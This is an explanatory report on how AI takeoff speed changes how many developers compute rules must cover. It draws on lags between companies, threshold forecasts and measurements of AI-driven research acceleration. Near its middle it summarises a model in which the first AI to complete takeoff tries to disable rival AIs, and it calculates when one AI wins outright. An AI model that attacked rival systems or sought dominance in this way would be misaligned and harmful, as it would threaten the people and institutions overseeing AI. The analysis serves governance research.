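# How takeoff speed changes how many actors AI compute rules must cover

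## What takeoff speed is and what compute rules do

Compute rules are laws and agreements that govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Developers train and run their systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, so a government that can monitor and control those chips can influence what developers do. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. Some people expect this to take months, others expect it to take years, and others doubt it will happen at all.

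The length of the transition affects how many actors a compute rule must cover. If it takes months, perhaps two or three companies will hold AI of the relevant kind during that time, and a rule that binds them may be enough. If it takes years, competitors, other states and people running freely published models have time to get such AI too, and the same rule would not cover most of them. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those with models at or near the most capable in existence) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it deliberately.

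### Compute and where it goes

Compute is computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Regulators measure a training run by its total FLOP and a machine by its FLOP per second, confusingly abbreviated FLOPS. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. At perfect efficiency, a cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

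Developers use compute in three main ways. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, using enormous quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers decide what to train next, and they take far more compute than outsiders tend to assume. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A rule that counts the FLOP of final runs would have counted the compute behind only about a tenth of that spending. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts research and development compute at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion.

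Companies often use AI chips they do not own. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The best-known developers also do not use most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that this supply is equal to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.

### Why regulators choose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating compute. An AI system needs data, algorithms, compute and talented people to combine them. More compute has reliably produced more capable models, so whoever controls large amounts of it can influence what developers build. Compute also has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs.

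Sastry and colleagues scored the inputs to AI on four properties, and rated compute high on all of them and data, algorithms and talent high on none. Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs permits, power lines and a large building. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Finally, few firms supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors,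 the chips that do most AI work.

They also note that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. Running a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. Compute therefore gives regulators good control over the development of frontier models but poor control over their use once copies have spread.

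A more serious objection is that compute is only a proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who holds that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer at inference, which adds nothing to its training compute. They can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model for typically less than 1 percent of the compute used in its initial training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises whole bodies of law on the same grounds, because they rely on the scale of initial training. Better algorithms also make compute a weaker proxy, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier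 AI Models* (2025) warns that this could make compute governance ineffective, and suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Defenders of compute limits reply that the alternatives are worse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international pause mechanism, acknowledges that compute measures risk only indirectly but argues that it is objective and allows early intervention. The paper also proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limits.

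The objections apply most strongly to a FLOP threshold that stays fixed for years. They are much weaker against using compute to identify large developers, since a company with hundreds of thousands of chips stays visible whatever it does with them. Takeoff speed complicates this a little, because research progress makes a threshold outdated and a fast takeoff would compress years of progress into months. At first, though, only the company that made the discoveries could use them.

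### Where takeoff begins and ends

The classic definition of takeoff is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, to superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra traces this definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and objects that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both imprecise. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones, two of which can mark the start and end of takeoff.

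Takeoff starts with the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the AI alone, using 5 percent of the company's compute, must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. Takeoff ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system qualifies if, placed in today's economy with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

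Between the two comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers as dispensable as coders. Some works measure takeoff from that milestone to superintelligence, including *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Published takeoff lengths are comparable only if they start and end at the same milestones.

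Takeoff could be fast because AI would be improving the research that improves AI. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments sooner. Better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, gets more out of each one. But good ideas become harder to find, and experiments need chips no matter how quickly the code is written, so both slow takeoff down. How long takeoff lasts depends largely on whether each doubling of the research speed-up takes more or less time than the one before.

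Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under ten months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten take about six and a half years. Both ratios come from the AI Futures Project. The median setting of its *AI 2027* model is roughly 0.7, and that of its December 2025 model is roughly 1.2 when better research taste is the only source of progress. The newer model also lets compute grow, which shortens the slow case.

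A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts several years. In Planned Obsolescence's description of the slow view, the feedback loop speeds up gradually because it needs automated factories and chip production as well as software. Sceptics expect no takeoff. For someone drafting a compute rule, their view resembles a very slow takeoff, because other developers have all the time they need to catch up.

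*How to pace the US frontier* uses a takeoff of 1.5 years purely as an example, and its authors say they are highly uncertain. Gan (2026) has since reported the figure as their estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of pacing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint agreements, uses it as a scenario input and recalculates its main results with 36 months. Eighteen months is convenient for calculations but should not be read as a forecast.

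### Start date, length and number of actors

People often confuse three questions about takeoff: when it starts, how long it lasts, and how many actors hold comparable AI during it. Cotra suspects that many of those who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon and a very slow takeoff after it. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which leaves more time between it and superintelligence. An early start is therefore no evidence of a short takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is mainly a forecast of when takeoff starts.

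The takeoff's start date determines how long a legislature has to prepare, while its length determines how long the rule must hold and how much conditions change in that time. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 40 percent during a three-month takeoff and 256-fold during a four-year one, if chip factories could keep up. Start date and length may be linked, but it is unclear whether earlier takeoffs would be faster or slower. In the December 2025 model, early starts tend to go with fast takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, is not sure that is right, because vast amounts of compute would already be in place if takeoff started late, and it might then be extremely fast.

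*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps arguments about AI risk, finds that takeoff speed has no direct effect on whether many actors end up with powerful AI, because progress could accelerate everywhere at once without any project pulling ahead. The well-known positions it summarizes combine speed and the number of powerful systems in different ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects explosive growth and a few dominant systems. Paul Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion, but a smoother one with many comparable systems. Robin Hanson expects many systems and an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, but no intelligence explosion.

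Takeoff speed affects the number of actors indirectly, through the lag between the leader and its followers. If a follower is six months behind, a four-month takeoff ends before the follower begins, while in a four-year takeoff the follower is present for all but the first six months. But if three companies are within a few weeks of one another, even a four-month takeoff has three participants. Theft could also add participants to a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A slow takeoff could still involve few actors if only one or two companies could afford each new generation of models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

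The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A compute rule that works makes takeoff longer than that, which gives followers outside the rule more time to catch up. A regulator who begins with three companies in a fast takeoff may therefore slow it enough that the rule has to cover more actors.

### Five kinds of compute rule

Compute rules differ in what they act on, and that largely settles who has to obey them.

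| What the rule acts on | What it does | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Models above a threshold | Sets duties, such as testing or notification, for any model whose training took more than a given number of FLOP | Whoever trains the model |
| Developers | Sets duties for a whole company once it passes a size test, including for models it never releases | The company |
| Chips | Licenses, records or forbids the sale, export or rental of AI chips | Chipmakers, exporters, cloud providers and their customers |
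| Uses of compute | Limits the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable | Companies that develop frontier AI |
| States | Commits governments by treaty to limits and to checks on one another | Governments, which must then bind their own companies |

Actual measures often combine these kinds of rules. The 2023 executive order called for reports on models, on clusters and on foreign customers of cloud providers. Limits on what compute is used for are the least familiar kind. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.

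How many parties each of these rules should cover depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to slow the leading American companies while safety research catches up, covering a handful of firms may be enough, and the AI Futures Project's worked example has three. That works only while rivals stay behind, and the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the purpose is to stop anyone from building AI above some level, the rule has to cover every actor capable of it, including hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international agreements, concludes that detecting hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as the compute threshold falls.

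Wider coverage also brings more risks. Sastry and colleagues warn of intrusions on privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a concentration of power in whoever controls the chips, and they recommend leaving out small-scale computing altogether. Whoever drafts or judges a compute rule therefore has to weigh the danger that could develop among actors it doesn't cover against these risks and the burden of inspecting companies that pose no danger.

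## Estimating how many developers will matter

The number of developers a compute rule has to cover depends largely on how long takeoff lasts and how far each developer is behind the leader. Nobody knows either quantity well, but a simple calculation combines them and shows which uncertainties matter.

### Comparing lags with the length of takeoff

Takeoff lasts T months, and developer i enters it L_i months after the leader. This lag must be less than T for developer i to enter before the leader finishes. By this test, the number of developers that matter is the number of lags shorter than T, including the leader's own lag of 0.

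If ten developers had lags of 0, 1, 2, 5, 7, 8, 12, 14, 20 and 30 months, only the first three would enter a 3-month takeoff before it ended. Eight would enter an 18-month takeoff in time, and all ten would enter a 60-month one.

| Length of takeoff (months) | Developers that enter before the leader finishes | Developers that get more than halfway by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
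| 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 36 | 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 10 | 9 |

The right-hand column applies a stricter test, counting only developers whose lag is shorter than half of T. When the leader finishes, developer i has been in takeoff for T − L_i months. A developer 14 months behind in an 18-month takeoff has had four months, so at the leader's pace it is 22 percent of the way through. A regulator who thinks the danger lies in the second half of takeoff could use this test and leave that developer out.

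The count is most sensitive to the length of takeoff, T, where developers' lags are close together. With these lags, increasing T from 3 months to 12 doubles the count, while increasing it from 36 months to 60 adds no developers.

Since nobody knows T, a regulator has to work with probabilities. Suppose takeoff has a 40 percent chance of lasting 3 months, a 40 percent chance of lasting 18 and a 20 percent chance of lasting 60. It is better to estimate each developer's chance of mattering than to use the average count, which is 6.4, because six developers are too many in the first case and too few in the other two. A developer that is 5 or 14 months behind matters unless takeoff lasts only 3 months, so its chance is 60 percent. One that is 20 months behind matters only if takeoff lasts 60 months, so its chance is 20 percent. A rule for every developer with at least an even chance of mattering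 would therefore cover eight. If missing a dangerous developer is much worse than inspecting a harmless one, a 20 percent chance may be enough to justify covering the other two.

These counts are for a rule meant to keep takeoff under control while it is happening. A rule meant to stop anyone from ever building such AI has to cover all ten developers eventually, and T determines only how soon.

### What changes a lag

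The formula treats lags as fixed, but followers can shorten theirs by copying. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by about four to eight months, but thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It therefore expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted and left nothing new to copy. On those figures, copying saves Chinese developers about four to eight months.

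Theft can remove most of a lag at once. Suppose the imaginary developer that is 20 months behind steals the leader's model in month 2 and gets it running in month 3. The count for an 18-month takeoff then rises from eight to nine. A regulator who looks only at today's lags would miss this possibility. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state, and warns that if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it right after they do. It suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the end.

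Secrecy has the opposite effect. In 2026, METR spent weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently the company thinks that a few facts about its methods would help its rivals. Secrecy also makes lags harder to measure, since a developer that keeps its best model in-house is further ahead than it appears.

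A leader with more chips than its rivals can also lengthen their lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A leader whose AI is already speeding up its research can also widen its lead. Suppose a follower is five months behind and moves at the normal pace, while the leader moves at twice that pace. In six months the leader makes a year's worth of normal progress. The follower needs five months to reach the leader's starting point and twelve more to cover the same ground, so it arrives in month 17, eleven months after the leader, and its lag has more than doubled. In practice the follower would also speed up once its own AI became good enough, so eleven months is a pessimistic estimate for the follower. Still, lags measured before takeoff may understate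 how far behind followers will be when takeoff starts.

The list of developers can change. If the imaginary developers with lags of 1 and 2 months merged, a three-month takeoff would involve two developers instead of three, though the merged developer might overtake the leader by pooling its chips. A government that took over its country's AI companies could turn three developers into one. The number grows when researchers leave to found a company and take what they know with them.

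Finally, the rule itself can change how many developers matter. If a rule binds only the three leading developers and lengthens their takeoff from 3 months to 9, the developers with lags of 5, 7 and 8 months enter before the takeoff ends, and the count rises from three to six. Slowing the leaders would also give those followers less to copy, which would offset some of the increase.

### The leads that forecasters and testers report

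Applying the formula to real figures requires measuring the gaps between models in months. Researchers usually do this by taking the follower's best score today and finding when the leader first reached it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, did this for cybersecurity in October. They found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored about the same as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

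The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart noted that Google had not been so close to the frontier since February. By 11 November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Three companies that overtake each other this often are probably not many months apart, though a gap of eight points does not convert directly into months.

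That fits the AI Futures Project's worked example, which assumes three frontier companies. Given those three and the project's estimate of China's lag, a 3-month takeoff involves only the American companies. In an 18-month takeoff, the best Chinese developer joins between month 4 and month 8 and is present for the remaining 10 to 14 months. Whoever runs the best open-weight model joins at around the same time, if open-weight models lag as far behind in automating AI research as they do in cybersecurity.

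On these estimates, regulators would have to account for Chinese developers only if takeoff lasted longer than a threshold somewhere between four and eight months, because a shorter takeoff would end before any of them entered it. Better security against copying would raise the upper figure towards twelve months, while theft would lower it, possibly to almost nothing.

These numbers give a minimum. A national lead measures the gap to the other country's best developer, so we can infer little from it about how many other developers are close behind that one. China could have one company six months behind, or five. Tests that anyone can run measure how models perform on tasks, but a company whose model scores well could still be poor at using AI for research or have too few chips to benefit from it. A regulator with legal powers could ask companies directly about their compute, staff and internal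 models, and would probably learn more from the answers than from a more precise public index.

### Whether several developers stay in contention

The formula counts the developers that enter takeoff. It doesn't estimate how many of them will remain serious competitors, and people who agree that takeoff will be slow disagree about that.

One side argues that small leads compound. Once AI does most of the research, a developer with slightly better AI makes progress slightly faster, which gives it better AI still. On this view, even if takeoff starts gradually, several comparable developers would stay level only if there were no intelligence explosion at all, for instance because a shortage of chips limited experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo has likewise argued that even a soft (gradual) takeoff can give one project a decisive advantage.

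A lead can become decisive without getting any longer. If a follower stays three months behind, then at the normal pace of research the leader is ahead by three months' worth of progress. If AI then speeds up both developers' research tenfold, the same three-month lead is worth thirty months of progress at the old pace. The formula gives a count of two developers in takeoff throughout, but by then the leader might have technology that the follower cannot counter.

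The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled when this leads to a single winner. In their model, the first AI to complete takeoff tries to disable its rivals, and the second tries to protect itself. Let takeoff last TT, the second AI's lag be LT, and the times needed to prepare an attack and a defence be AT and DT. The attack is ready at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. One AI wins if the attack comes first, and since TT appears on both sides, it cancels:

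AT < LT + DT

If the second AI is 90 days behind and needs 5 days to defend itself, the first one wins unless its attack takes more than 95 days to prepare. In one example, where lags are on the order of months and attacks and defences take days, the chance of a single winner is 92 percent or more regardless of how long takeoff lasts.

This is consistent with the earlier count, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many AI systems survive after takeoff, whereas a compute rule has to cover every actor in takeoff. Their result also depends on strong assumptions: the AIs take equally long to complete takeoff, the first attacks as soon as it can, bargaining is impossible, and, in the simple version, there are only two contenders. Some of these assumptions could well fail in a long takeoff, since governments would have years to prepare defences or shut down a dangerous system.

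Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also do not welcome a single winner. They argue that if each AI has a one in ten chance of sharing human values, a large population of AIs will probably include some allies, while a single winner will probably be hostile. They admit that persistent conflict among many AI systems could outweigh this advantage. If they are right, a rule that slows only the leader has a side benefit, because it helps other developers narrow the gap and makes a single winner less likely. People who fear races and accidents more than domination would consider the same effect harmful.

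The other side of the dispute expects a slow takeoff to attract competitors. In a slow takeoff, AI is useful and earns a great deal of money for years before it far surpasses people, so investors and governments have reason and time to back new developers. The leading developer also needs customers to pay for its next data centres, and selling access to its model gives others a chance to distil it. In a three-month takeoff, the leading developer could keep the model to itself.

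Newcomers would need chips, and the supply is growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, quarterly additions would be about four times as large after an 18-month takeoff as at its start, and 39 times as large after four years. That would be plenty of hardware for new entrants unless the leaders bought it all, which their profits might let them do.

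The dispute depends on whether lags grow or shrink during takeoff. The compounding argument is strongest if followers cannot copy what leaders discover, but at present they copy a lot. Google's return to near the top in October also counts a little against it, since a lead that compounded quickly should have been hard to close. But the argument is mainly about a stage at which AI does most of the research, and there is no reason to think a few months of 2026 are representative of that stage.

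Even someone who is sure that one developer will win needs a rule that covers the other developers until they have lost. In the 18-month example, eight developers have dangerous AI or are on the way to it before the leader finishes. The compounding argument supports dropping some of them once the leader has clearly pulled away, but not leaving them out at the start.

### How fast AI is speeding up research

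The most direct evidence on takeoff speed comes from METR's work at Anthropic. The technology writer Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. The team reviewed data on training compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

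The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, but METR has a record of disagreeing with the company when it sees cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

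Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

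Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and experiments, and in the simple model Cotra uses, it grows with the square root of each. Doubling the rate of progress without extra compute for experiments takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so research labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at a labour boost of roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

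If this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main reason for doubt is that part of any increase in research labour only offsets the growing difficulty of the work, so a company's pace of progress can stay at double even as its AI becomes more helpful. METR's measurement shows that progress has become faster, but the length of takeoff depends on whether it keeps accelerating, which the measurement doesn't settle.

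Lifland and colleagues think it will. They estimate that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by then at less than 4 percent. They went on to date the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | When it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
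| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI boosts their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only those runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of this concerns when takeoff happens, but one of their forecasts also bears on how long it lasts. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their end point for takeoff, will arrive before 2028. If it does, and takeoff had not yet begun when they wrote in November 2026, takeoff would last less than fourteen months. At most seven of the ten imaginary developers would enter a takeoff that short. A real Chinese developer four to eight months behind might or might not enter it.

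The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year, which is a reason to put wide margins around this one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the figure was 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. After METR's report, AI-driven acceleration was estimated to be five months ahead of the original scenario. One company's partly redacted data was the biggest single reason for the change.

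AI may be speeding up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere. If so, the lags between companies are changing, and a regulator estimating the number of contenders would need measurements like METR's, made the same way at every leading company.

One reason to expect a longer takeoff is that AI still seems poor at having new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models try to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The published method lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain. Newer models that already knew of the method, and so did not have to discover it, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

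This is compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the ideas. The gap between coding and supplying ideas affects the length of takeoff, which begins with automated coding and cannot finish until AI is also better than people at research. If automated coding arrives soon and good ideas remain difficult for AI, followers have longer to catch up. But the test covers a single invention, and models have been improving so quickly that a result from October 2026 may not hold for long.

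Some limits may also remain no matter how intelligent a system is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, the Pfizer researcher Luuk (2026) argues that a cleverer system chooses better hypotheses but still has to wait for the results of each test. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would work, its chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)r. If one in ten would work, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent, so the cleverer agent is 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

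Luuk simulated six situations, with 100 runs for each level of intelligence, and found that one of these two agents had an advantage of 1.8 to 8.9 times over the other. The time each test took mattered more. A perfect chooser needed 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

This is a good argument against the takeoffs of minutes, hours or days Luuk has in mind, at least where they depend on physical experiments. It is much weaker against a takeoff of several months. AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that his bottlenecks are weaker there. His agents also cannot devise quicker tests, which is the first thing a clever researcher would try. The slowest tests in AI research are large training runs. If takeoff required six of them in a row and each took two months, it would last at least a year, and six of the ten imaginary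 developers would enter it. If small experiments could replace most of those runs, the minimum would fall to a few months, and only three or four developers would enter.

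## Counting the models above a fixed or moving threshold

Lags between developers are hard to measure, so several laws use a simpler test, a FLOP threshold for models. Lawmakers setting such a threshold need to know how many models will exceed it in a few years and how many companies will have trained them.

The number of models above a fixed threshold can rise quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold. About a year later, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported at least 324.

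### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is the best-known forecast of how many models will exceed the higher thresholds used in law. Kumar and Manning estimate how many operations total spending on AI compute will buy, and what share of those operations will go to training. They then divide that share among runs of different sizes, in the proportions seen in the past, and count the runs above the threshold.

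As an example with invented numbers, suppose developers use 2 × 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest run accounts for half of it.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Share of training compute | Average run (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 90% | 3 × 10^26 | 6 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 9% | 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1% | 2 × 10^24 | 10 |

Six models exceed 10^26 FLOP that year, and 15 exceed 10^25. At the recent rate of 4.6-fold a year, training compute would grow tenfold in about 18 months. If the relative sizes of runs stayed the same, every run would be ten times as large, so 15 new models a year would exceed 10^26 and 25 would exceed 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore captures more new models each year, because the cheaper, more common runs grow large enough to exceed it.

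Kumar and Manning's real forecast has the same pattern. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, with a median of 165. They expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, so reaching the median of 165 takes about three new ones a month. That is not a dramatic change from 2024, when developers announced about two a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

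### Epoch AI's higher projection

Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from the cost of the cluster, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year. Notable models are those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or historically important. Epoch draws each model's size, relative to the largest run, at random from the historical distribution of relative sizes.

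| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the count reaches 80 at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median does. If it grew at a constant percentage rate from there to 235 at the start of 2030, it would be about 137 at the end of 2028. That is 1.7 times Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

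The order of the calculation is a likelier explanation for Epoch AI's higher figure than the definition of a model. Kumar and Manning begin with a compute budget, which limits how many large runs there can be. Epoch AI adds up the compute only at the end, as a check. When an early version of its calculation implied more electricity than seemed feasible, Epoch AI cut the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Its definition of a model lowers its total, because it leaves out models that are not notable and counts all the versions built on one training run as a single model.

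The counts also depend on the assumed mix of large and small runs. Epoch AI found that using the mix from an unusual year could change its counts by up to a factor of two, which is more than the gap between the two medians. When it tested the method on past data, using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Errors of this size are small for a threshold that dozens of models exceed, but large for one that only a handful exceed.

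### How the forecasts compare with the public record

Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Another eight had no estimate. The median projection was ten models above that threshold by the start of 2026, so the list neither confirms nor refutes it.

The size of the largest run is better evidence. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first runs above 10^27 FLOP came a year after the first above 10^26, in early 2026. But the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either companies have trained larger models without revealing the compute, or they have used their chips for something else.

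Leading AI developers certainly have the chips for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest known AI data centre, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. That cost already exceeds the conservative scenario's figure for the largest cluster in 2030, though the scenario's figure covers only hardware. A single run using the whole site for 100 days, with the chips at 40 percent of their rated speed, would reach about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

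Much of the compute has gone to experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while its projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, then GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, was below the 10^26 threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which gave rivals little reason to copy its scale. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

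Official disclosures have not made counting much easier. In August 2026, when the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that providers had published 39 of the training data summaries the rules require. These summaries cover models of every size, so their number cannot be compared directly with either forecast. Google had published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider that had published any.

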